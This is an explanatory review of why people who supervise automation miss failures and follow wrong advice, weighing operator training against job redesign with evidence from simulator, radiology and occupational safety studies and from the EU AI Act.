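# Training versus job redesign for human oversight of automated systems

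## How people fail when they supervise automation

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person, the overseer, monitors it and steps in when it fails. Airline pilots do this while the autopilot flies, as do control-room operators in power stations and chemical plants. Drivers of partly automated cars, radiologists who read scans with the help of software, and people who approve the actions of AI systems do similar work. Organisations count on the overseer's power to override the machine as a safeguard, but experiments going back decades show that overseers often miss breakdowns and follow wrong advice they could have checked.

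An organisation can try to reduce these errors by training its overseers or by changing their job, and safety professionals usually rank changing the job higher. Whether that ranking holds for overseeing automation depends a good deal on how the errors arise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an early and much-cited paper on the problem, points out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. One of these tasks is checking a machine that the plant installed because it does the job better than the operator.

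### One job and five terms

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people operating a simulated life-support system in a remote space capsule. The simulation, AutoCAMS 2.0, reproduces the main demands of a control room. Automatic controllers hold oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. When a component breaks, a master alarm lights up and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Most faults take two to four readings to confirm. The operator then sends a repair order, and if it does not match the fault, the alarm stays red. Throughout, the operator must also log the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to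 a connection check that appears about twice a minute.

An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not signal it. If the alarm fails and the oxygen level drifts out of range, an operator who does nothing because no warning light came on makes this error. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction or recommendation from the automation. For example, the alarm works but the aid displays "leaking valve" when the valve is stuck open, and the operator orders the repair for a leak.

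Complacency and automation bias are ways of working that make errors likely, rather than errors themselves. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, so that failures go unnoticed. In the capsule, a complacent operator stops opening the graphs between alarms. The definition refers to the failure rate because nobody can watch everything, and an operator who checks a very reliable subsystem at long but sensible intervals will eventually miss something without having been complacent. To call someone complacent, a researcher therefore needs a standard for how much checking the situation required. Manzey and colleagues based theirs on a task analysis that listed, for each fault, the readings an operator must open to confirm or refute the diagnosis.

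*Automation bias* is relying on an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the information oneself. For example, an operator reads "leaking valve" on the screen and accepts the diagnosis without opening the graphs. Complacency concerns how someone watches a process rather than how they reach a decision, but the two overlap in practice, and this example fits both descriptions.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. The concept is older than either of the other two and does not depend on trust in a machine. Drawing on Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge put the limit for even a highly motivated person at about half an hour. She warned that making operators keep a log is a poor remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the capsule operator catches an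 oxygen drift in the first ten minutes of a shift but misses the same drift two hours later, a vigilance decrement is the likely cause. If he misses it in the first ten minutes because he trusts controllers that have never failed, the cause is complacency. Whether the operator has other tasks also helps distinguish the two. Experiments in 1993 found complacency when operators had manual tasks to do at the same time, whereas a vigilance decrement also appears in people who are only watching.

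### Not looking, and looking without seeing

Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, argues that they are overlapping effects of how people allocate attention. An overseer has to divide limited attention among several tasks, and each correct output from the machine makes further checking seem less worthwhile. The overseer checks a little less, and because the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that runs faster the more reliable the machine is, since skipping a check then rarely has bad consequences.

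On this account, a lapse of attention can mean that the overseer does not look at the relevant information, or looks at it without registering what it shows.

Failure to look is the easier of the two failures to demonstrate. Manzey and colleagues describe two experiments from 2008, run on essentially the same simulated task, in which participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. In one experiment 21% did so and in the other 75%, most of them without having checked the diagnosis properly. In Manzey and colleagues' own 2012 data, operators completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to run test interventions in the system, which take more time and effort. The operators who skipped the most steps had the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis.

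Operators can miss automation failures even when the relevant display is in view. In a 1997 study, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman laid the display of an automated task over the display of a manual task, so that operators busy with the manual work were already looking at the place where an automation failure would show. This did not restore their monitoring, which suggests that their attention, and not only their gaze, was elsewhere.

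The AutoCAMS experiments give stronger evidence because they recorded what each operator opened before the mistake. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned the system and passed a test on its faults. Fourteen then worked without an aid, while the other 42 used one of three versions of a diagnostic aid, which differed in how much they did beyond the diagnosis. The researchers told these 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, and then a wrong one.

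Eighteen of the 42 operators with an aid (43%) followed its false diagnosis. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 operators without an aid identified it correctly. The error rate ranged from 36% to 50% across the versions of the aid, which was not a significant difference. Seven of the 18 operators who followed the false diagnosis had not fully checked it. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was false, but still sent the wrong repair order.

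Operators who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as one would expect if they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis moved through the readings at the same pace as when the aid had been right. They seem to have kept checking the readings after they had stopped taking in the results.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to test this interpretation. They used 88 new participants, half of whom had already received one wrong diagnosis from the aid. They stopped the simulation when each participant accepted or rejected a final wrong diagnosis, then asked what the participant had just seen. Eleven people had accepted it, and six of them had not checked it fully. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was at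 its standard level, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Seeing the contrary evidence and discounting it, which is what many people imagine automation bias to be, was the rarest kind of error in this experiment.

Four people is a small sample to base a theory on. The computer logged clicks, and a click does not prove that someone read the number. The questions also came after the decision, so a participant could have registered the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. Plain forgetting is a poor explanation, though, because only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the false diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked. Manzey and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from a 2007 flight simulator study by Sarter,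 Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the indicator showing the flight computer's mode and still got the mode wrong. Mumaw and Billman conclude in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that eye-tracking can establish which instruments a pilot looked at and in what order, but is a limited guide to what the pilot understood.

### Experience helps, up to a point

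*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, though students in a laboratory may be easier to mislead than professionals. Research in radiology has since produced figures by level of experience.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

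| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the automated suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points among the least experienced and about 37 among the most experienced. The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to judge these cases correctly, but they still misjudged more than half of them.

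The exact size of these drops should be treated with caution. The study compared images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, rather than aided reading to unaided reading, so part of the gap may exist because the images with wrong suggestions were harder. An error rate of twelve in forty is also far higher than a clinic would tolerate in a product. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classifies simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than as demonstrations.

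*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study with a better comparison, and its results are more favourable to experts. Nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called the false-alarm scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marking in view. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Dratsch and colleagues found the same pattern when the supposed AI overstated the danger: inexperienced readers followed it more often than either of the other groups. Experience therefore seems to protect well against false alarms in particular. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that it protects completely, and the mammography figures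 suggest that it does not protect completely against wrong suggestions in general.

### What each remedy is supposed to change

*Training* covers any measure that changes what overseers know or can do without changing their job. In the capsule, this could mean drilling the operator on the symptoms of each fault, explaining when the aid tends to go wrong, or letting him experience a wrong diagnosis before one has real consequences. Most training addresses failure to look by teaching the operator which readings to open and why the effort is worthwhile. The eleven AutoCAMS operators who opened everything already knew what to open, so training to prevent looking without seeing would have to keep operators expecting a contradiction.

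*Job redesign* is any change to the overseer's duties, authority, staffing, workload or order of work. Its two main forms work differently.

*Role design* means deciding what the overseer judges, when, with whom and with what accountability. In a redesigned capsule job, the aid might withhold its diagnosis until the operator has entered his own. He would then have to use the contents of the graphs to reach an answer, which directly addresses the problem of looking without seeing. A weaker redesign, requiring him to tick a box to confirm that he has opened each graph, would address only failure to look.

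The other form removes *competing workload*, the other duties that take attention or time needed for supervision. Here the capsule operator would hand the carbon dioxide log and the connection check to someone else, or to a machine. Most obviously, he would have more time to look. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that attention is the scarce resource, he should also take in more of what he looks at. But the vigilance decrement appears in operators who have nothing to do except watch, so this remedy carries its own risk.

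### What the experiments count

Studies of these remedies report four main outcomes, and a remedy can improve one while it worsens another.

The *detection rate*, the natural measure for omission errors, is the number of automation failures that overseers notice divided by the number that occur. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 participants monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one target and raised one false alarm. Only 34% correctly identified the miss. With one such event per person, a figure like this is the share of people who caught a failure, and we can't infer from it how often any one of them would catch the next.

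The *commission error rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that overseers follow. The AutoCAMS figure of 43% is an example. This rate and the overseers' accuracy on cases with wrong recommendations do not always add up to 100%, because on a scale with several categories a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, therefore separately measures how far each decision is from the true category and from the AI's suggestion.

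The *share of necessary information checked* measures *verification*, the checking of an automated output against independent information before accepting it. Researchers like this measure because they can record it on every trial instead of waiting for a rare automation failure, but it is an unreliable proxy for safety. Aided operators in the first AutoCAMS experiment opened on average 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly, yet 43% of them then followed its first wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had not opened significantly more of the readings than those who missed it. The measure doesn't detect when operators open a reading but miss what it shows, so a remedy that only makes them open more readings can raise the score without reducing errors. The information also has to be independent, because if one faulty sensor feeds both the diagnosis and the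 graph, opening the graph will only confirm the mistake.

A fall in the number of checks is not always a bad sign. Over the three aided blocks, the AutoCAMS operators opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they kept opening about the same share of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort.

The *wrongful rejection rate* is the number of correct outputs that overseers override or ignore, divided by all correct outputs. It measures a form of what Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call *disuse*, the neglect of automation that would have helped. They distinguish this from *misuse*, or overreliance on automation. Disuse can worsen results. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports that people working with an aid mostly did worse than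 the aid would have done alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model by itself scored 92%. Some physicians with access may have rejected good answers, and others may have phrased their questions in ways that didn't produce good answers. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

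Leaving this measure out would make any remedy that increases suspicion look good. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found that people doing an air traffic control task were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was correct, but made more errors when it was wrong. The AutoCAMS figures allow a rough estimate of how often an aid can be wrong before it reduces overall accuracy. When the aid was right, aided operators diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly, against 91% for operators without it. When it was wrong, 57% of aided operators diagnosed the fault correctly, against 93% of those without it. If *f* is the share of the aid's diagnoses that are wrong, aided accuracy is 1.00 × (1 − *f*) + 0.57 × *f*, unaided accuracy is 0.91 × (1 − *f*) + 0.93 × *f*, and the two are equal when *f* is about 0.20. Below an error rate of roughly one in five, an operator who ignored this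 aid would make more mistakes than one who used it as these students did. The estimate rests on small groups and a single wrong diagnosis, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious. Where one commission error can kill someone and a wrongful rejection causes only a minute's delay, much more suspicion is justified.

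## Why training is ranked below redesign, and how good the grounds are

The idea that it is better to change a job than to train the person who does it comes from occupational safety, where most of the dangers are physical. Specialists in that field use a *hierarchy of controls*, a ranking of safety measures that puts removing a hazard first and training, procedures and protective equipment last. Hospitals have adopted it, and European law on AI follows a similar order. The evidence for the top of the ranking is decent, but it is much weaker for choosing between training overseers and changing their duties, which is the choice that matters most to them.

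### Where training and redesign stand in the ranking

The best-known version, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels. In a workshop that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent, *elimination* would mean buying parts that need no cleaning, and *substitution* would mean using a harmless cleaner. An *engineering control* would enclose the tank and extract the fumes. *Administrative controls* change how people work, for example through shorter shifts at the tank, written procedures or training. *Personal protective equipment*, here a respirator, comes last.

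Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, set out the assumptions behind such rankings. The first is that accidents happen when people come into contact with hazards, so removing the hazard works best. The second is that people make mistakes, so a measure is safer the less it requires people to do. The third is that the stronger measures are, on average, harder to design and introduce.

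Most job redesign falls on the same NIOSH level as training. Liberati and colleagues sorted 42 safety measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned, and classed 35 of them as administrative. Only three of those 35 were training. Ten reorganised care on the ward, for instance by reducing noise and disturbance during key tasks. Another ten settled roles and responsibilities, changed shifts or made better use of the mix of skills. All of these measures rank as weak, so the NIOSH ranking doesn't support the claim that a new role or a lighter workload beats training.

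Healthcare has a finer ranking that does separate some of them. When a patient comes to serious harm, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, an investigation that looks for underlying causes and ends in recommendations. RCA2, a revised form of the method, comes with an *action hierarchy* that grades recommendations as stronger, intermediate or weaker. The less an action depends on staff remembering to do the right thing, the higher its grade. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, a one-page chart, gives an example of each kind of action, including these:

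| Grade | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Engineering control | Tubing connectors that fit only the correct device |
| Stronger | Standard equipment | One make and model of medication pump throughout the hospital |
| Intermediate | Lower workload | Extra staff who help when workloads peak |
| Intermediate | Fewer distractions | A quiet room for programming pain-relief pumps |
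| Intermediate | Simulation training with refreshers | Practising patient handovers in a simulation lab, with a debriefing |
| Intermediate | Redundancy | Two nurses calculating a high-risk dose independently |
| Weaker | Double check | One person calculating a dose and another reviewing the calculation |
| Weaker | Training | Demonstrating how to use awkward equipment |

On this chart, removing competing workload ranks above a demonstration or a lecture but level with repeated simulation training. The rank of role design depends on whether the second person works independently. Having two nurses each work out the dose counts as an intermediate action, while having one nurse review a colleague's figure counts as a weaker one. The same distinction applies to the space-capsule operator in the AutoCAMS experiments. He provides redundancy if he has to enter his own diagnosis before he sees the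 machine's. If he reads the machine's diagnosis and approves it, he is performing a double check, as is nearly everyone who signs off the output of an AI system.

### The same order in European law

The EU AI Act (2024) applies a similar order to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use in hiring. Article 9(5) requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. For risks that remain, the provider must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. Last, the provider must give the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, information and, where appropriate, training. The order is looser than NIOSH's because the provider must give the deployer this information however well the design measures work.

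Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, especially where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of a tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

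Authority and support are matters of job design. But these articles do not limit how many cases an overseer may handle or what other duties they may have, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The most specific rule on job design covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

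Article 4 covers AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, and is in effect a training duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, weakened that duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints both wordings. The old text required organisations to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The new text calls for them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The regulation's preamble justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

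The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed Articles 9, 14 and 26 without rewording them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new deadlines for high-risk systems in 2027 and 2028. They are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. Those articles include the order of measures in Article 9(5) and the oversight rules in Article 14.

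So in October 2026, only the literacy duty among these provisions is binding. The Act places training last among a provider's safety measures, but for now an organisation can comply with the Act's provisions on overseers by offering some training.

### The argument for the ranking

People who rank training low usually start by pointing out that many errors are lapses of attention, and that teaching does little for someone who already knows what to do. A nurse who gives a drug without checking for allergies almost certainly knows that she should check. Clinicians know that they should clean their hands between patients, but they need to do it so often that even those with the habit sometimes forget. A prompt when ordering the drug, or a dispenser by the door, addresses these lapses more directly than another lecture would.

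Hospitals often recommend training anyway. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined 214 investigations of serious incidents in Hong Kong's public hospitals. Only 87 of the 504 root causes (17%) concerned education and training, but 466 of the 760 recommendations (61%) did. Another 152 root causes were failures to follow a policy or guideline. Many reports called these "violations" when the staff member had forgotten a step or had not been aware of the situation. The AutoCAMS results also fit this part of the argument, since most of the operators who followed the first false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed.

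This treats training only as the delivery of facts, but practice can also build habits and expectations. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions. Long experience is not a training course, but these radiologists had presumably learned something that helped. Some errors also come from ignorance. Liberati and colleagues cite a proposal by the safety engineer Fred Manuele that training might work better than an engineering control when a hazard arises because staff do not know a procedure. An overseer who has not been told when the machine tends to fail is in that position.

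Another reason for the ranking is that any measure that needs people to act correctly every time will fail at some rate, and even a low rate produces failures over many repetitions. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs a week and has an independent 1% chance of a lapse on each. The chance of at least one lapse in the week is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training that halves the lapse rate lowers this only to about 39%. Redesign can remove the opportunity for a mistake, as a connector does when it cannot fit the wrong tube.

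However, few changes to an overseer's job work like the connector. One of the hospitals that Liberati and colleagues studied introduced software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. The researchers classed this as an engineering control. The software ensures that the pharmacist performs the check, but she can still miss a wrong dose. Like training, lighter workloads, clearer authority and longer review times lower the lapse rate without removing the opportunity for error. Experiments are needed to find out which of them lowers it more, because the arithmetic can't show this.

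Another drawback of training is that its benefits fade over time. People forget skills they rarely use, and overseers of reliable machines rarely have to deal with a failure. Staff also leave, and their replacements need the same course. In teaching hospitals, trainees move between units every month and sometimes every week, so a course for one unit's staff soon needs repeating.

But job redesign may not last either. A hospital can cut its extra staff in the next budget, and an overseer's protected hour for checking can fill with other work. A physical connector is far more durable than either. The RCA2 chart partly accounts for fading skills by grading simulation training as intermediate only if staff have periodic refreshers.

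Redesign is also ranked higher because it reaches more people. A course helps those who attended and paid attention, whereas a change to the equipment affects everyone who uses it, including temporary staff on a night shift. This argument is strong for equipment but weaker for changes that managers have to introduce ward by ward, and under the ranking's own assumptions the better measures are harder to introduce. If a redesign would prevent half of all errors but has only a one in five chance of going ahead, its expected benefit is a 10% reduction, less than that of a mediocre course that prevents 15% and is certain to take place. Design mistakes also reach more people than teaching mistakes, because a badly designed review screen misleads every overseer who uses it, while a bad instructor misleads one class.

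### What happened to accidents

The best support for the ranking comes from studies that counted injuries. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 followed a series of measurements over time. The researchers compared broad classes of measure:

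| Class of measure | Finding on accidents at work |
|---|---|
| Engineering controls | More effective than other approaches, above all where nobody has to decide to use them |
| Combined measures within an organisation or across its levels | Moderate to strong effects, particularly with engineering controls included |
| Laws and regulations | Smaller effects, though across very large groups of workers |
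| Enforcement | Small effects, but more consistent ones |
| Safety climate, such as leadership training and feedback | Modest effects over short follow-up |
| General coaching, feedback and safety training | Less effective, and training ineffective without other efforts |
| Physical exercise programmes | No effect |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that these results agree with the hierarchy of controls. They also find strong evidence that measures directed at a group or an organisation work better than trying to change individual behaviour. This is the closest their review comes to endorsing job redesign, since redesign is something an organisation does.

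The order in the lower half of the table is less certain. It comes mostly from comparing different studies in different industries rather than from trials that directly compared one class of measure with another. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality. The reviewers list training among the measures for which the evidence is limited or insufficient, so the evidence does not establish that training fails on its own. The same list includes administrative controls, the category in which NIOSH places most changes to roles and workloads. Employers also introduced much of the training to reduce injuries of all kinds without addressing any particular hazard, whereas a course for overseers could address particular hazards.

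Training does change what people do. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2011) found 22 randomised trials from 1996 to 2007. It reported results as a standardised mean difference, *d*, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For safe behaviour on the job, the median *d* was 1.09. If scores follow a normal distribution, this means the average trained worker behaved more safely than about 86% of untrained workers. For health, which covered injuries, illnesses and early symptoms, the median was −0.04, which is effectively zero.

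The behaviour result holds up fairly well. Six of the 13 effect sizes come from a single Swedish trial with office workers, but the median is still about 1.16 if each trial counts once. The health finding needs more care. The reviewers called the evidence "insufficient", meaning that they could not establish a benefit, not that they had ruled one out. Only five trials contributed, and several measured skin problems or muscle pain in office and care workers. Two concerned safety hazards (cuts from box cutters in supermarkets and accidents on farms), and both gave a *d* of 0.06. Injuries are rare enough that a trial of ordinary size can easily miss a real reduction.

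Still, the gap between behaviour and health suggests that it is risky to judge an oversight course by what overseers do afterwards. A course can change how people sit at a desk without easing their pain if posture was not the main cause. Likewise, it can teach overseers to open more of the readings without helping them catch more wrong diagnoses. The AutoCAMS operators who caught the first false diagnosis had not checked significantly more than those who missed it.

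The trials that Robson and colleagues reviewed also weaken the claim that the benefits of training soon fade. In the Swedish trial, the effects on behaviour were large after six months, although other trials found much smaller effects after about the same time. Of the 34 courses for which the reviewers could count sessions, 23 consisted of a single session, and many sessions lasted less than an hour. Poor results from such brief training are weak evidence about repeated practice in a simulator. One of the Swedish "training" groups also consisted of teams in which only the supervisors received feedback, which looks more like a change in management than training.

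Medicine has tested education on its own more often, usually with disappointing results. Two systematic reviews of efforts to improve diabetes care found that educating clinicians had a negligible effect on patients' blood sugar compared with measures such as case management and changes to the care team. In Australia, Bruno and colleagues evaluated a national programme to reduce prescriptions of proton pump inhibitors, stomach-acid drugs that many patients take for longer than they need. Family doctors received figures comparing their prescribing with that of other doctors, educational material, and an online tool for auditing their own patients. Pharmacies dispensed 1.7% less of the drugs, but the rates at which patients stopped them or moved to a lower dose, the programme's main targets, did not change significantly.

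The Australian result shows why education often fails and why such failures can be unfair tests of it. The public drug scheme did not subsidise the lower strength of the most commonly prescribed drug of this type, so doctors who had learned the lesson still faced an obstacle to acting on it. The evaluators also did not monitor how many doctors used the programme's interactive parts. Active forms of education, such as a visit from a trained colleague, can improve care about as much as computerised decision support does, but they take more staff time and hospitals use them less.

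Newer reviews have not established the ranking more firmly. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), by a team at the research institute RAND Europe, covers 53 reviews published from 2015 onwards. The team found the underlying studies sparse, varied and often poor. Some measured safety knowledge but not whether injuries fell. Twelve of the 53 reviews dealt with education and training, four with technology and engineering, and only two with organisation and management. These counts suggest that researchers have studied training much more than redesign, even though redesign is ranked higher.

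### Why a pile of weak recommendations proves little

Another body of research seems to show that training fails in practice. Researchers collect reports on hospital incidents, grade each recommendation on an action hierarchy and count the grades. Kwok and colleagues graded 82% of the Hong Kong recommendations weak and 2% strong. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, combined 4,579 recommendations from hospitals in several countries and classed fewer than 7% as strong. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 Australian investigations and graded 51% of their recommendations medium and 43% weak.

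These are counts of what investigators proposed. A researcher who reads "retrain the ward staff" grades the recommendation as weak because the hierarchy puts training in that category, and nobody checks whether the retraining took place or whether the incident happened again. Kwok and colleagues state that they did not review outcomes. Lea and colleagues found that the studies in their review judged recommendations either against such a hierarchy or by whether incidents recurred, and that reporting of recurrence was incomplete. Using the counts as evidence that training does not work is circular, because the low grades came from training's low rank in the hierarchy.

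Liberati and colleagues describe an earlier systematic review that classed 78% of the measures in its sample as administrative and warned that training and education "might do more harm than good". The 78% figure shows only how common administrative measures were in the sample, so it cannot support a claim about harm.

The grades also depend on fine distinctions in wording. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's chart, a new procedure or policy is a weaker action. Kwok and colleagues graded a new policy as weak but reviewing or enhancing an existing one as medium. Lea and colleagues also graded adjusting or improving a policy as medium, and it was the largest category in that group. An investigator can therefore raise the grade by proposing to improve an existing policy instead of writing a new one. Such differences may explain part of the gap between Hong Kong's 82% and Australia's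 43%. The counts also overlap, because the 4,579 recommendations that Lea and colleagues analysed include the 760 from Hong Kong.

The counts show that hospitals often recommend training, and the Hong Kong figures suggest that they do so even when nobody has identified a lack of knowledge. That is a good reason to criticise how hospitals choose remedies. But the counts don't establish whether a stronger recommendation would have prevented more incidents, and Bowditch and colleagues note that there is little evidence linking incident investigations of any kind to a fall in patient harm.

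### From physical hazards to missed errors

Liberati and colleagues doubt that the hierarchy is useful even in hospitals. They object that a category such as "training" groups together measures as different as a slide lecture and a group simulation. They also argue that the ranking ignores whether a measure addresses the actual cause of a problem. A measure that depends heavily on behaviour may work well if it does, while an engineering control aimed at the wrong cause will achieve nothing. Finally, they object that the ranking considers only the content of a measure, not whether influential clinicians support it or managers sustain it.

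These objections are persuasive, but they are arguments rather than results. Liberati and colleagues classified what four teams had planned and did not measure whether the 35 supposedly weak measures worked. Neither their study nor the counts of weak recommendations can therefore show whether the ranking is right. Liberati and colleagues do see some use for the ranking as a prompt for ideas. In one technique they describe, staff work through a series of questions, each pointing to a different type of control, and come up with more numerous and varied options than they otherwise would.

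The ranking is also hard to apply to overseers. In a factory, an engineering control puts a barrier between the worker and a hazard such as a blade or a chemical, but when a person supervises automation, the hazard is a wrong output and the person is the barrier. Dyreborg and colleagues' evidence for engineering controls therefore bears on the machine and the harm it can do. It is little help in deciding whether to train overseers or change their duties, and none of the accidents in their review was an automation failure that a supervisor missed.

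Engineering controls worked best when nobody had to decide to use them, and this part of the evidence may carry over to human oversight. If it does, an aid that withholds its diagnosis until the operator has entered his own should be more dependable than a written instruction to form an independent view first, because an operator in a hurry can ignore the instruction. This is an inference from guards and barriers, and it would need testing on overseers.

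The hierarchy ranks human oversight itself as a weak control, so following it strictly would mean first removing the need for a person to catch failures. That goes further than putting redesign before training. The capsule's designers could fit valves that fail in a safe position. A company that uses AI agents could run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. Article 14 of the AI Act takes a similar approach, in that it aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after other measures.

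A more accurate machine can reduce the number of errors that get past the overseer even if the overseer checks less. Let *f* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong and *m* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer misses. The share of all outputs that are wrong and get through is then *f* × *m*. A better machine lowers *f*, while training and job redesign both lower *m*. Suppose 40 outputs in every 1,000 are wrong and the overseer misses 40% of them, so 16 get through. If engineers cut the wrong outputs to 10, the overseer will probably check less, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts. But even if the miss rate rises to 60%, only 6 get through. Since the miss rate can rise from 40% to at most 100%, a factor of 2.5, cutting wrong outputs by a larger factor always reduces the number that get through.

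The figures are invented, and they treat all wrong outputs as equally harmful. Engineers remove the failures they know about, and those that remain may be rarer, stranger and more serious. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, and this applies here too. An organisation often keeps an overseer for the failures nobody foresaw, and there is no connector to redesign for those. The overseer needs some idea of how the system normally behaves, which training can supply, and enough time and attention to notice when it behaves differently, which depends on the job.

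## What training achieves

Courses for overseers have different aims. Practice improves people's skill at the work itself. Instruction about limits explains when and why the machine goes wrong. Attention training teaches people to divide their attention deliberately between tasks, and failure exposure lets them see a wrong output before one can do harm. Results vary so much between these methods that there is no useful answer to whether "training" works.

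### Practice

Practice should help by freeing attention. The space-capsule operator in the AutoCAMS experiments also has to log carbon dioxide levels and respond to connection checks. Once these tasks become routine, he can give more attention to the oxygen display. Practice also preserves the skill he needs to take over from the automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency, cites a 1997 paper by Kaber and Endsley that lists the decay of manual skill among the drawbacks of leaving people to watch a machine work.

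But people do not necessarily use spare attention to monitor the machine. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) gave people up to 60 minutes of practice on flight-simulation tasks and found that it did not reduce their complacency. An hour is not much, but years on the job do not remove complacency either. Singh and colleagues (1998) found it in experienced pilots, and Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found it in experienced pilots with instrument ratings, the qualification for flying in cloud.

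Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicts when two aircraft will come too close to each other. When the aid failed to flag one such conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they had no aid. Eye-tracking showed that those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than they did without the aid, even though they knew how to read it.

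Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Their account of attention suggests that this is because practice with a reliable machine consists mostly of watching it work correctly. More practice could therefore even increase complacency.

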